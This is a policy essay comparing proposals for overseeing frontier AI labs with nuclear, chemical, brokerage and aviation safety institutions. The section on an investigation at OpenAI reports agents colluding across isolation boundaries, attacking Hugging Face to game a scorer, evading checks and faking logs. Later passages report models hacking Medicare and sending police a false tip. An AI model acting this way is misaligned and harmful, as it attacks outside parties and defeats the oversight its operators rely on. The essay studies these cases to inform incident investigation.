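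In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi welcomes the work but says it falls well short of what Altman promised. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired say much the same. They may bear a grudge, but the published terms support their criticism. Apollo can only suggest whom it would like to meet, so it has less access than a resident inspector at a reactor, who can enter any room.

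### Who would hire the inspector

Hughes wants Congress to create an AI oversight office that would place its own examiners in every frontier laboratory from the earliest stages of a model's design. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) proposes a body of perhaps five members that could investigate companies, demand regular reports, write rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders against catastrophic threats. Sunstein leaves open whether it should license companies and whether they should fund it. He would like it to be independent of the president, but doubts that the Supreme Court would now allow that. Both proposals are outlines by individual writers rather than bills.

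The closest proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the developer. A commentator's newsletter, Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, sets out the tiers. Large developers would publish a safety framework and have an independent auditor check each year that they follow it. Those with over \$5 billion in revenue and at least \$10 billion of spending on AI development in three years would also hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. This organisation would continuously judge whether the framework itself is adequate, including for models used only inside the company.

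Hughes objects that companies would choose and pay their own judges, as banks paid the credit rating agencies that approved bad mortgage securities before 2008. Another concern, raised in the newsletter, is that a shortage of licensed verifiers could keep new companies out of the market. The bill partly addresses both concerns with rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly study of the verifiers by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for this kind of verification, emphasises that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work was poor. But Gujarat's auditors needed a licence too, so the reliability of verification would depend largely on whether anyone rechecks the verifiers' work.

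Anthropic's draft bill also lets developers pay their evaluators, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Charlie Bullock, who considers the bill better than the FRONTIER Act on auditors' access to information but weaker on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns.

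| Arrangement | Access | Who chooses and pays | Power to stop | Rotation or other protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank examiners | Permanent, inside the bank | Public agency | Agency can order changes | Five-year limit for chief examiners at one agency |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of a risk team | Anthropic chose METR; no financial dependence allowed | None | Can publish, and contest redactions |
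| Hughes's office | Permanent, from early design | Public agency | Agency can enforce its rules | Three-year limit |
| Sunstein's commission | Investigations and required reports | Government, perhaps with industry money | Emergency orders, probably with court review | Several members, ideally hard to dismiss |
| FRONTIER Act | Continuing assessment of the largest developers | Developer hires a licensed verifier | Emergency restrictions by the government | Conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly study |
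| Anthropic's draft | Continuing | Developer pays a registered evaluator | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Pay not linked to results |

Even Fathom wants the FRONTIER Act to let officials make a company close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. What happened at Silicon Valley Bank supports this. An agency that has strong powers only in emergencies will tend to wait for one, and by then its examiners' earlier findings may be of little use.

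The bill's prospects are uncertain. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a December vote on a combined package. Democrats then won both houses of Congress, and Frank Pallone is in line to become the committee's chairman in January (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses. In the Senate, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have another draft on catastrophic risk (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). Amodei now wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, along with risk assessments, audits, limits on AI improving itself without people, and a slower pace overall (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*,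 November 2026).

States have gone further than Congress. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Illinois has passed a law that will require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and that California will soon begin to designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) expects that states may continue to move faster. The FRONTIER Act would replace state laws on frontier safety with federal rules, and Anthropic's draft bill would override several of them. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that, after criticism, Anthropic promised to make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators.

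An auditor hired by the developer, as in Illinois, is in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors before the experiment. A state that doesn't want to employ its own inspectors could assign the auditors itself, pay them from a common fund and have a second team repeat some of their work. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, this would cost very little compared with what those developers spend on training.

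## Industries that police themselves: nuclear operators, chemical makers and brokers

The companies in an industry can inspect one another instead of paying an outside auditor. They usually do this through a self-regulatory organisation, a body run or funded by the industry that sets and enforces rules for its members. Its staff know the technology better than most government inspectors, but they have more reason to be lenient. American nuclear operators, chemical makers and stockbrokers have all tried self-regulation, with quite different results.

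### Hostages of each other

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island plant failed, and the reactor shut itself down. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open, so cooling water drained away. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators took this to mean it had closed, concluded that the reactor had too much water, and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, though very little radiation escaped.

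The same kind of valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where workers later found the corroded reactor lid. The operators there made the same mistake, but the reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. Nobody passed the lesson on to the crew at Three Mile Island.

Other utilities had done nothing wrong, but the accident turned the public against them too. The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), took his title from this predicament. Suppose that an accident costs the company responsible $D$, and also costs each of the industry's $n$ companies $L$ in lost public confidence. A safety measure that reduces the chance of an accident by $\delta$ is worth its cost $c$ to the industry if

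$$c<\delta(D+nL),$$

but the company that has to pay for it gains only if $c<\delta(D+L)$. With invented figures of 50 companies, $D$ of \$2 billion, $L$ of \$500 million and $\delta$ of 0.1 percent, the company would spend up to \$2.5 million on the measure, although it is worth \$27 million to the industry. The other 49 companies therefore have a good reason to make it spend more.

### Two weeks at the plant

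The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Its leader was a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine, and many of the early staff also came from the navy. Every company with a power reactor joined.

About every two years, INPO sends a team of roughly fifteen to twenty people to each plant for two weeks. Some are engineers and operators on loan from other utilities. They watch the staff work, compare what they see with INPO's written standards and discuss the problems with the managers, who must reply with a plan to fix them. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 but doesn't publish the rating. It reveals the rating at a closed annual meeting of chief executives, where an executive with a bad rating must face peers whose own companies would suffer from an accident at his plant.

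The utilities also jointly own an insurer that covers damage to their plants. It requires INPO membership and charges less for plants with good ratings. INPO can't shut a reactor down, but the NRC can, and Rees thought that threat gave INPO much of its influence.

Confidentiality makes it easier for plant staff to admit mistakes, but it also means outsiders have more trouble judging INPO. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports from a campaign group because the industry had supplied them voluntarily.

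At Peach Bottom, the plant that the NRC shut down over sleeping operators, INPO's inspectors identified the trouble more than two years before the shutdown, but peer pressure changed the management only after the government had acted. According to a chronology by the watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert, INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" there in December 1984 and called the problems longstanding. In 1985 an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls, yet the plant kept running until March 1987. In early 1988 INPO's president wrote a scathing letter to the board of the owner, Philadelphia Electric, about its plans for recovery. The company's president resigned, its chairman retired early, and the plant restarted in 1989.

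### Better reactors, several explanations

American reactors produced less than 60 percent of their potential output in 1980 and have produced about 90 percent since the early 2000s. Emergency shutdowns per reactor fell from around seven a year to fewer than one by the late 1990s. These figures measure reliability more directly than safety, but an emergency shutdown can also be the first step towards an accident.

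INPO's share of the improvement is hard to measure because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also ordered changes to equipment, control rooms and training. Many reactors were new in 1980, and their operators gained experience. Some of the worst performers closed in the 1990s, which raised the industry average.

Starting in 1999, utilities also sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Catherine Hausman (2014) compared reactors before and after their sale with reactors that had not changed hands, and found that safety did not get worse after a sale and improved on some measures. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that deregulation and consolidation raised output by about 10 percent, mainly through fewer and shorter outages. The sales came too late to explain the gains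 of the 1980s.

Critics of the NRC unintentionally strengthen the case for INPO. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". If that was true, federal rules deserve less credit for the improvement. INPO probably helped, with a strong regulator behind it, by an amount nobody can measure.

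### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's equivalent of Three Mile Island was the far deadlier gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people in December 1984. Canadian chemical makers started a programme called Responsible Care the following year, and the main American trade association made it a condition of membership in 1988. Members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety, and reported their own progress.

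Unlike INPO, Responsible Care had many non-members in its industry, so economists could compare them with members. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) measured performance by the toxic releases that American plants must report to the government, adjusted for toxicity, plant size and type of business. From 1987 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members.

Perhaps companies with difficult pollution problems were more likely to join, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to correct for this by using the characteristics of other firms in the same industry to predict whether a company would join. They still found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent relative to comparable plants, while pollution in the whole sample was falling by 4 percent a year.

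In a companion paper, however, the same two economists found that Responsible Care reduced accidents by about 69 percent. That estimate covers 1988 to 2010, which includes some years after the association began requiring outside certification. The contrast with pollution makes sense if companies are hostages of each other, because an explosion at one plant makes the public afraid of every chemical company, while somewhat higher emissions rarely make the news.

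During the years covered by the pollution studies, members did not have to let an outsider check their reports. The association had no equivalent of INPO's ratings, so a company could fall behind without executives at other companies finding out. Nor did it expel companies for poor performance. A company could therefore benefit from the programme's reputation with little effort.

### The brokers' own police

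The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) has much stronger powers. It is a private non-profit that took its present form in 2007, though its predecessor dates from the 1930s. By its own count, FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms and 630,000 people. Most firms that sell securities to the American public must belong to it, and their fees fund it.

If a FINRA examiner finds that a broker has put a retired client's savings into an unsuitable investment, FINRA can bring a case before its own hearing panel. The panel can fine the broker or ban him from the industry. He can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. The SEC also approves FINRA's rules and can change them. Congress increased the SEC's power over such bodies in 1975 after they performed poorly. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, describes the SEC as having moved from standing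 by in case self-regulation failed to being directly involved in it.

Outsiders discovered one of the worst failures. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq market rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for many popular shares. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices, and so the dealers' profit, to at least a quarter of a dollar. In 1996 the SEC concluded that FINRA's predecessor, which ran Nasdaq, had failed to police the dealers, and made it spend \$100 million on better enforcement.

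FINRA missed Texas financier Allen Stanford's \$7 billion fraud. A committee of its board found in 2009 that FINRA had received several credible warnings years earlier, but its staff had doubted that they had jurisdiction over the certificates he was selling. FINRA also does not reliably remove bad brokers. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) found that about 7 percent of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders.

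Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the advocacy group Better Markets, which sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately, even under SEC oversight. But the SEC was also slow to act on its own warnings about Stanford, so these failures don't show that a government agency would have done better alone.

### A FINRA for AI

FINRA became the model for several AI proposals in the summer of 2026. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a standards body, funded mostly by industry and overseen by the federal government. Its board would include independent experts and people from open-source AI. The body would choose benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier, wherever they were made, and exempt the rest. It would update its tests perhaps every quarter, and eventually write its own and keep them secret from developers.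 Once the tests had proved reliable, companies could sell a frontier model in the United States only if it passed them. In a serious situation, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the companies.

Days later, a Bloomberg article, which Claims Journal also ran as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. The new regulator would report to the SEC, but the tests, the funding and the SEC's exact role were undecided. Companies had just seen the government force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and press OpenAI to change a model before release, and they wanted something more predictable. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised Hassabis's plan. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite a report that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg privately told President Trump that a national AI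 regulator was a flawed idea.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) contains the most detailed design. Membership would be compulsory for any American company with a model trained with at least $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. Independent board members would outnumber those from industry by two or three, and new independent members would need majority support from both groups. A government supervisor could ask for a rule by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. That power is sensible because the industry would otherwise do best to write one acceptable set of rules and then stop.

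Thomas would fund the body through a levy on companies that supply computing power, so that no single developer could threaten to withhold its fees. The levy would protect less well against Google, which supplies computing power and also builds frontier models. FINRA has 3,200 members and can risk offending one of them, but a body with only a few members would find it much harder to oppose the largest.

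The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out two more ways a body that tests AI would differ from FINRA. Its tests of a frontier model might reveal a new way to attack computer networks, which would be a military secret, and its early access to every such model would make it a prime target for spies. It would also have no settled science of AI testing to rely on, while a FINRA examiner can compare a broker's trades with written rules.

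Self-regulation has critics on both left and right. Steele (2026), a former Treasury official writing for the progressive Roosevelt Institute, accepts it only as one part of a public system in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*. His colleague Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, wants democratic oversight that involves workers and civil society. On the right, a Washington Examiner article called self-regulatory bodies an "administrative state inside the administrative state". A later Examiner article, *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), recalls that criticism but suggests such a body may suit AI.

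Steele's point is hard to answer because FINRA enforces laws that Congress has passed, and AI has no comparable body of federal law. Thomas also accepts that legislation is essential. American courts do not let a private body's rules take effect without government approval, and in 2024 an appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

### Victor's nuclear model

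David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on INPO's advisory board, prefers the nuclear example. In the Los Angeles Times in September, he distinguished between learning about new risks, which INPO does, and punishing companies that break rules. He wants the big American AI companies to start a small peer-review body and let others join later. He would staff it with well-paid independent engineers, since companies won't want to lend key employees to rivals or expose their secrets. He considers Amodei's embedded evaluators similar in function but not independent enough.

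In KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, a radio interview, Victor acknowledged that nuclear power mainly offers lessons about operating a technology, while AI also carries risks from inventing new systems. The nuclear industry's history supports this distinction. INPO's international counterpart had reviewed Japanese plants before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, but its reviews focused on daily operations and did not cover whether a plant's design could withstand a large tsunami. The organization has since widened its reviews.

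He also said that nearly all successful self-regulation has happened because a government was ready to impose something worse, and he worries that the US government no longer seems ready to do that. In the newspaper article, he doubted that any AI incident so far was serious enough to make the companies act.

AI companies also compete for the same customers, whereas most utilities in 1979 had local monopolies and lost nothing by helping one another. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (2026), calls AI companies hostages of one another partly because one company's recklessness may push the rest to follow. That pressure works against self-policing, and utilities in 1979 had no such reason to copy their worst neighbour. Hausman's results are mildly encouraging, because reactors were as safe after their new owners began competing on price as they had been before.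 But those owners sold identical electricity and had few product secrets to protect.

### The one-page accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended but didn't sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

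Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or single testing method. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which may later become law.

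The accord's use of an outside auditor improves on the early version of Responsible Care, but the accord is otherwise closer to that programme than to INPO. Each company chooses its own auditor, no one rates the companies against one another, and there is no penalty for falling short. The signatories could fix part of this without new legislation by having one team inspect all of them and show every chief executive the results.

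Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December. They committed to having minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have their board committees meet by then. A federal task force, which was announced on 4 October, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around the start of February, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

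The plan for a FINRA-style regulator has moved more slowly. Thomas recounts that Hassabis wanted one operating before the end of 2026. Senators left for their pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. On 2 December, Ramzanali and Lenhart still described the regulator as one of several ideas people had suggested.

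## Learning from accidents and near misses: aviation

Nobody told the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant that a valve had stuck open at another plant, Davis-Besse. In aviation, airlines, manufacturers and governments have spent decades building a system to pass on that kind of lesson, and people who want AI companies to report their incidents often cite it. In September 2026, Sam Altman suggested public reporting inspired by aviation, according to Gizchina's *Sam Altman Says AI Accidents Are Unavoidable* (2026).

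### One broken fan blade

On 17 April 2018, a fan blade snapped in an engine of a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 flying from New York to Dallas. Part of the engine's cover hit the side of the aircraft and broke a window, and one passenger died. The pilots landed in Philadelphia.

American rules required the airline to notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately and to preserve the wreckage and the flight recorders. The international rules come from the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Under its Annex 13, the country where an accident happens investigates it and notifies the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built. Those countries may send their own experts. French investigators took part in this case because a half-French company had made the engine. Under Annex 13, the only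 purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and apportioning blame is ruled out.

The NTSB can demand records and testimony, but it doesn't regulate anyone, so it has no past decisions about an aircraft to defend. Lawyers can't use its conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages. It lets the manufacturer, the airline and the FAA help establish the facts, because they know the aircraft best, but it writes the analysis itself.

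Investigators saw signs of metal fatigue on the broken blade the same day. Three days later the FAA ordered airlines to inspect the most heavily used blades of that type within 20 days. In its final report, in November 2019, the NTSB concluded that the blade had struck the engine casing at a point where the impact could break up the cover, a danger that certification tests had not revealed. It recommended a redesign. The FAA must answer such recommendations within 90 days but doesn't have to follow them, and the NTSB publishes the answer with its own assessment. The FAA did not propose making the redesign mandatory until December 2023, and that proposal would have given airlines until July 2028 to comply.

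A blade had already broken in much the same way on another Southwest 737 in August 2016, without injuring anyone. Investigators understood the warning, and the engine's maker recommended inspections. A year later the FAA proposed to require them, but it moved too slowly and hadn't finished the rule when the passenger died.

### Reporting what nearly happened

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early because of a misunderstanding and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

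The FAA set up a reporting programme for near misses in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports the next year. A pilot who strays from her assigned altitude can send NASA an account within ten days, and NASA removes anything that identifies her before sharing it. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it may still find that she broke a rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence, provided that the mistake was inadvertent and she has no other violation in the past five years. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than two million reports.

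A simple model shows why protecting the reporter matters. Suppose that each time a hidden fault appears, it causes an accident with probability $a$. Otherwise the crew escapes and reports it with probability $r$, and someone fixes it. The chance of a fix before the first accident is

$$\frac{r(1-a)}{a+r(1-a)}.$$

With $a=0.01$, this is 66 percent if crews report 2 percent of their escapes, and 95 percent if they report 20 percent (all invented figures).

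The model works only if someone acts on the report, which may not happen. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found in existing records that a helicopter and an airliner had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other there 15,214 times in just over three years. The FAA already had the data but had not moved the helicopter route.

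### A thirty-ninefold improvement

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) estimated that one airline passenger died per 350,000 boardings worldwide from 1968 to 1977, and one per 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022. The risk halved about every nine years. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024. The next year was worse. The Washington collision and the Air India crash in Ahmedabad alone killed 327 people.

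The most ambitious claim for learning from incidents concerns the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which American airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA formed in the late 1990s. The team studies past accidents and incident data, identifies the changes that would have prevented the most deaths, and gets its members to adopt them voluntarily. The FAA reports that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83 percent from 1998 to 2008, but it credits new aircraft, regulations and "other activities" as well as the team. At the worldwide rate of improvement, the risk would have fallen by about 54 percent in ten years. The team was also responding to 1996, an unusually bad year in which two crashes killed 340 people, so the risk would probably have fallen somewhat without it.

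Jet engines became far more reliable, crews could find their position by satellite, and they could practise emergencies in simulators. It's hard to separate these advances from the investigations, because investigators often identified the problems that engineers then solved. After a crash in New York in 1975, the meteorologist Ted Fujita worked out that a violent local downdraught, which he called a microburst, had forced the aircraft down. Microbursts caused more crashes over the following years, until airports and aircraft got equipment to detect them and pilots learned how to escape them. No microburst has caused a fatal American airline crash since 1994.

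Better aircraft can't be the whole explanation either. Barnett and Reig Torra found about 36 times as many deaths per boarding in the most dangerous group of countries as in the safest, although their airlines buy aircraft from the same few makers. The countries also differ in wealth, airports and regulators. All have formally accepted the rules on investigation, but many don't follow them. In 2023 the airlines' trade body complained that governments had published final reports on only 96 of the 214 accidents in the previous five years. Learning from incidents probably did much to remove particular causes of death, such as microbursts, but nobody has a defensible figure for its share of the overall improvement in safety.

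### Six days at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented AI accident so far. According to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Hugging Face detected, contained and disclosed the intrusion, and OpenAI then traced it to its own models. OpenAI announced its finding on 21 July.

OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research to study what its agents had done, separately from the review of its monitoring system. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the three spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They took no payment, though they accepted about \$400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. They interviewed nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited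 reasoning, and the contents of a message board the agents had built.

The visitors learned from this that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to deceive the automated scorer. They attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They also spent much of their effort trying to get around a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built.

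But OpenAI decided which questions and dates the visitors could examine. The visitors couldn't assess its safeguards, its planned repairs, how training had produced the behaviour, or a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems by agents. An air accident report with the same limits would describe how the blade broke but not how the airline had maintained it. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, although METR could state whether something important was missing. METR, which unlike the NTSB needs an invitation to investigate, admits that the fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected its judgment calls in drafting the report, though it stands by its conclusions.

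Two of the three visits happened only because METR pointed out gaps in the data and OpenAI agreed to fill them. The Decoder reports that for a thorough investigation, METR would want to run the models itself, interview staff, read complete transcripts and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR couldn't question the main model in the July case because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

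### Conditions that aviation could rely on

Airlines could learn from crashes because society could still investigate after even a terrible crash, similar accidents kept happening, flight recorders survived, and the same aircraft designs stayed in use for decades.

The AI incidents of 2026 were clearly survivable, but future ones may not be. An institution that learns only from disasters cannot help prevent one that nobody survives, because the only evidence available beforehand is near misses. Some near misses do recur. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May, and agents from other companies have done so too. This was the kind of repeated warning that pilots report to NASA.

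The records are in some ways better than a flight recorder's, because they include what the agent wrote to itself before acting. But an agent, unlike an aircraft, can tamper with its records. METR found faked records of commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts, all of them small and obvious experiments. Agents had also gained control of a system that held the message board by 19 July, a day before OpenAI made the copy that METR used. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the messages but can't rule it out. There were so many transcripts that the visitors relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, though copies of the model had taken part in the attack. Incidents are also difficult to reproduce. Participants in a workshop described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* pointed out that an AI system may respond differently to similar conditions.

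AI models differ most from aircraft in how long they last. A redesigned engine cover is still worth fitting ten years after the accident because the same 737s are flying. An AI developer may replace a model before an investigator could finish a typical report. But the agents had communicated through a shared store of software packages that didn't keep their activity separate, and that flaw would matter with any model. Investigators may therefore get more lasting lessons from the test environment, the monitoring and the company's decisions than from one model's behaviour.

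In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) express a related fear that investigators who focus on "rogue" models will end up helping the company make its defence. They list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. These bodies can compel evidence, but most are looking for violations. In aviation, investigations into the cause of an accident are separate from those that seek someone to punish, and both have legal powers, whereas for AI only investigations that seek someone to punish have such powers.

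### Eighty-four days

An aircraft accident is usually obvious, but AI agents can do damage that neither the developer nor the victim notices. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* reports that news emerged on 23 September that an OpenAI model had hacked into Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Parnes (2026) writes in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that 84 days passed before Australia was told. Parnes is an executive at a security company and has an interest in stricter rules, but 84 days is still a long delay.

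*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that in July an Anthropic model in testing sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic found out in late September and told the police in early October, so a reporting deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would not have prevented most of the delay. Another Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website between May and August, after a practice form failed to load.

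| System | What must be reported | When | Independent investigation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American aviation | Accidents and listed serious incidents | Immediately | By the NTSB, with legal powers |
| California's AI law | Critical safety incidents, mostly involving death, injury or a catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Not required |
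| European Union's AI rules | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | 2 to 15 days after the developer learns of its model's role, under a voluntary code | Not required |
| US federal guidance, October 2026 | Incidents and near misses in training and testing | Voluntary | Recommended help from outside auditors, without legal powers |

California officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but European rules don't require developers to share lessons with one another. GovAI recommends mandatory reporting of near misses, including those during training and internal use, and independent investigation of the serious ones. It also recommends specifying which data a company must keep, as the rules on wreckage and recorders do for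 airlines.

The federal guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), at least gives companies common terms. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. It counts even if nobody outside the company is harmed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a near miss is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Actions that a hacker induced don't count as control incidents. Aviation's definitions depend largely on deaths, injuries and damage to the aircraft. The AI definitions leave more room for argument, because a company that doesn't want to report an action can decide it wasn't significant.

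### Candour and punishment

Timothy Laseter, a business professor quoted in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026), thinks the worst outcome would be firms hiding weaknesses because reporting them automatically led to punishment or a shutdown. GovAI suggests trying legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

Aviation supports only part of this argument. NASA's programme protects individuals who admit honest mistakes, but it excludes accidents, which airlines must report whether or not they are protected. The closest equivalent in AI would be a confidential channel, run by a body that can't fire or fine anyone, where an engineer could report that an agent had almost escaped a test. Protecting the whole company after an attack on someone else would go much further than NASA's programme does.

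The US government has sent mixed signals. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that in October Jay Clayton, who leads the president's AI task force, said it was considering compulsory reporting and told developers "If your product does that, you are responsible". On 12 November the task force discussed legal relief, which news reports describe differently. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report, describes a 12-month limit on liability meant to encourage AI companies to report. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies whose defences an AI-driven attack overwhelms. The relief Geller describes would help victims like Hugging Face, while the version in Shorouk News could also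 help developers like OpenAI. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that standards for developers to report incidents were still in progress.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create a federal investigator modelled on the NTSB. They point out in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* that no agency now has both the mandate and the expertise to do this work. The new investigator could compel documents and testimony and hire outside experts such as METR. It would open an investigation only after a defined trigger and would protect some confidential information. This would fix the main weakness of METR's six days at OpenAI, though the new body would need computing power and people able to read millions of words of transcripts.

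The government's existing AI testing centre would be a poor place to put it without major changes. The centre has \$10 million a year and no permanent leader, and it has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Former officials say its staff have been asked to report informally to a White House office. The NTSB's budget is roughly fourteen times as large, and airlines and the FAA can both accept its findings because it is independent.

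Singapore has taken the comparison with aviation furthest. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said in September that AI may eventually need a safety regime similar to civil aviation's. In the Straits Times article *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, the law professor Alan Tan imagines a United Nations agency for AI like ICAO, but notes that everyone agrees on the need for safe aircraft and there is no such agreement about AI. Governments also accepted common aviation rules because their airlines needed permission to land in one another's countries. A country that ignores the rules can lose that permission, whereas an AI model can be downloaded across a border without it.

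## Liability and insurance: making operators pay for harm

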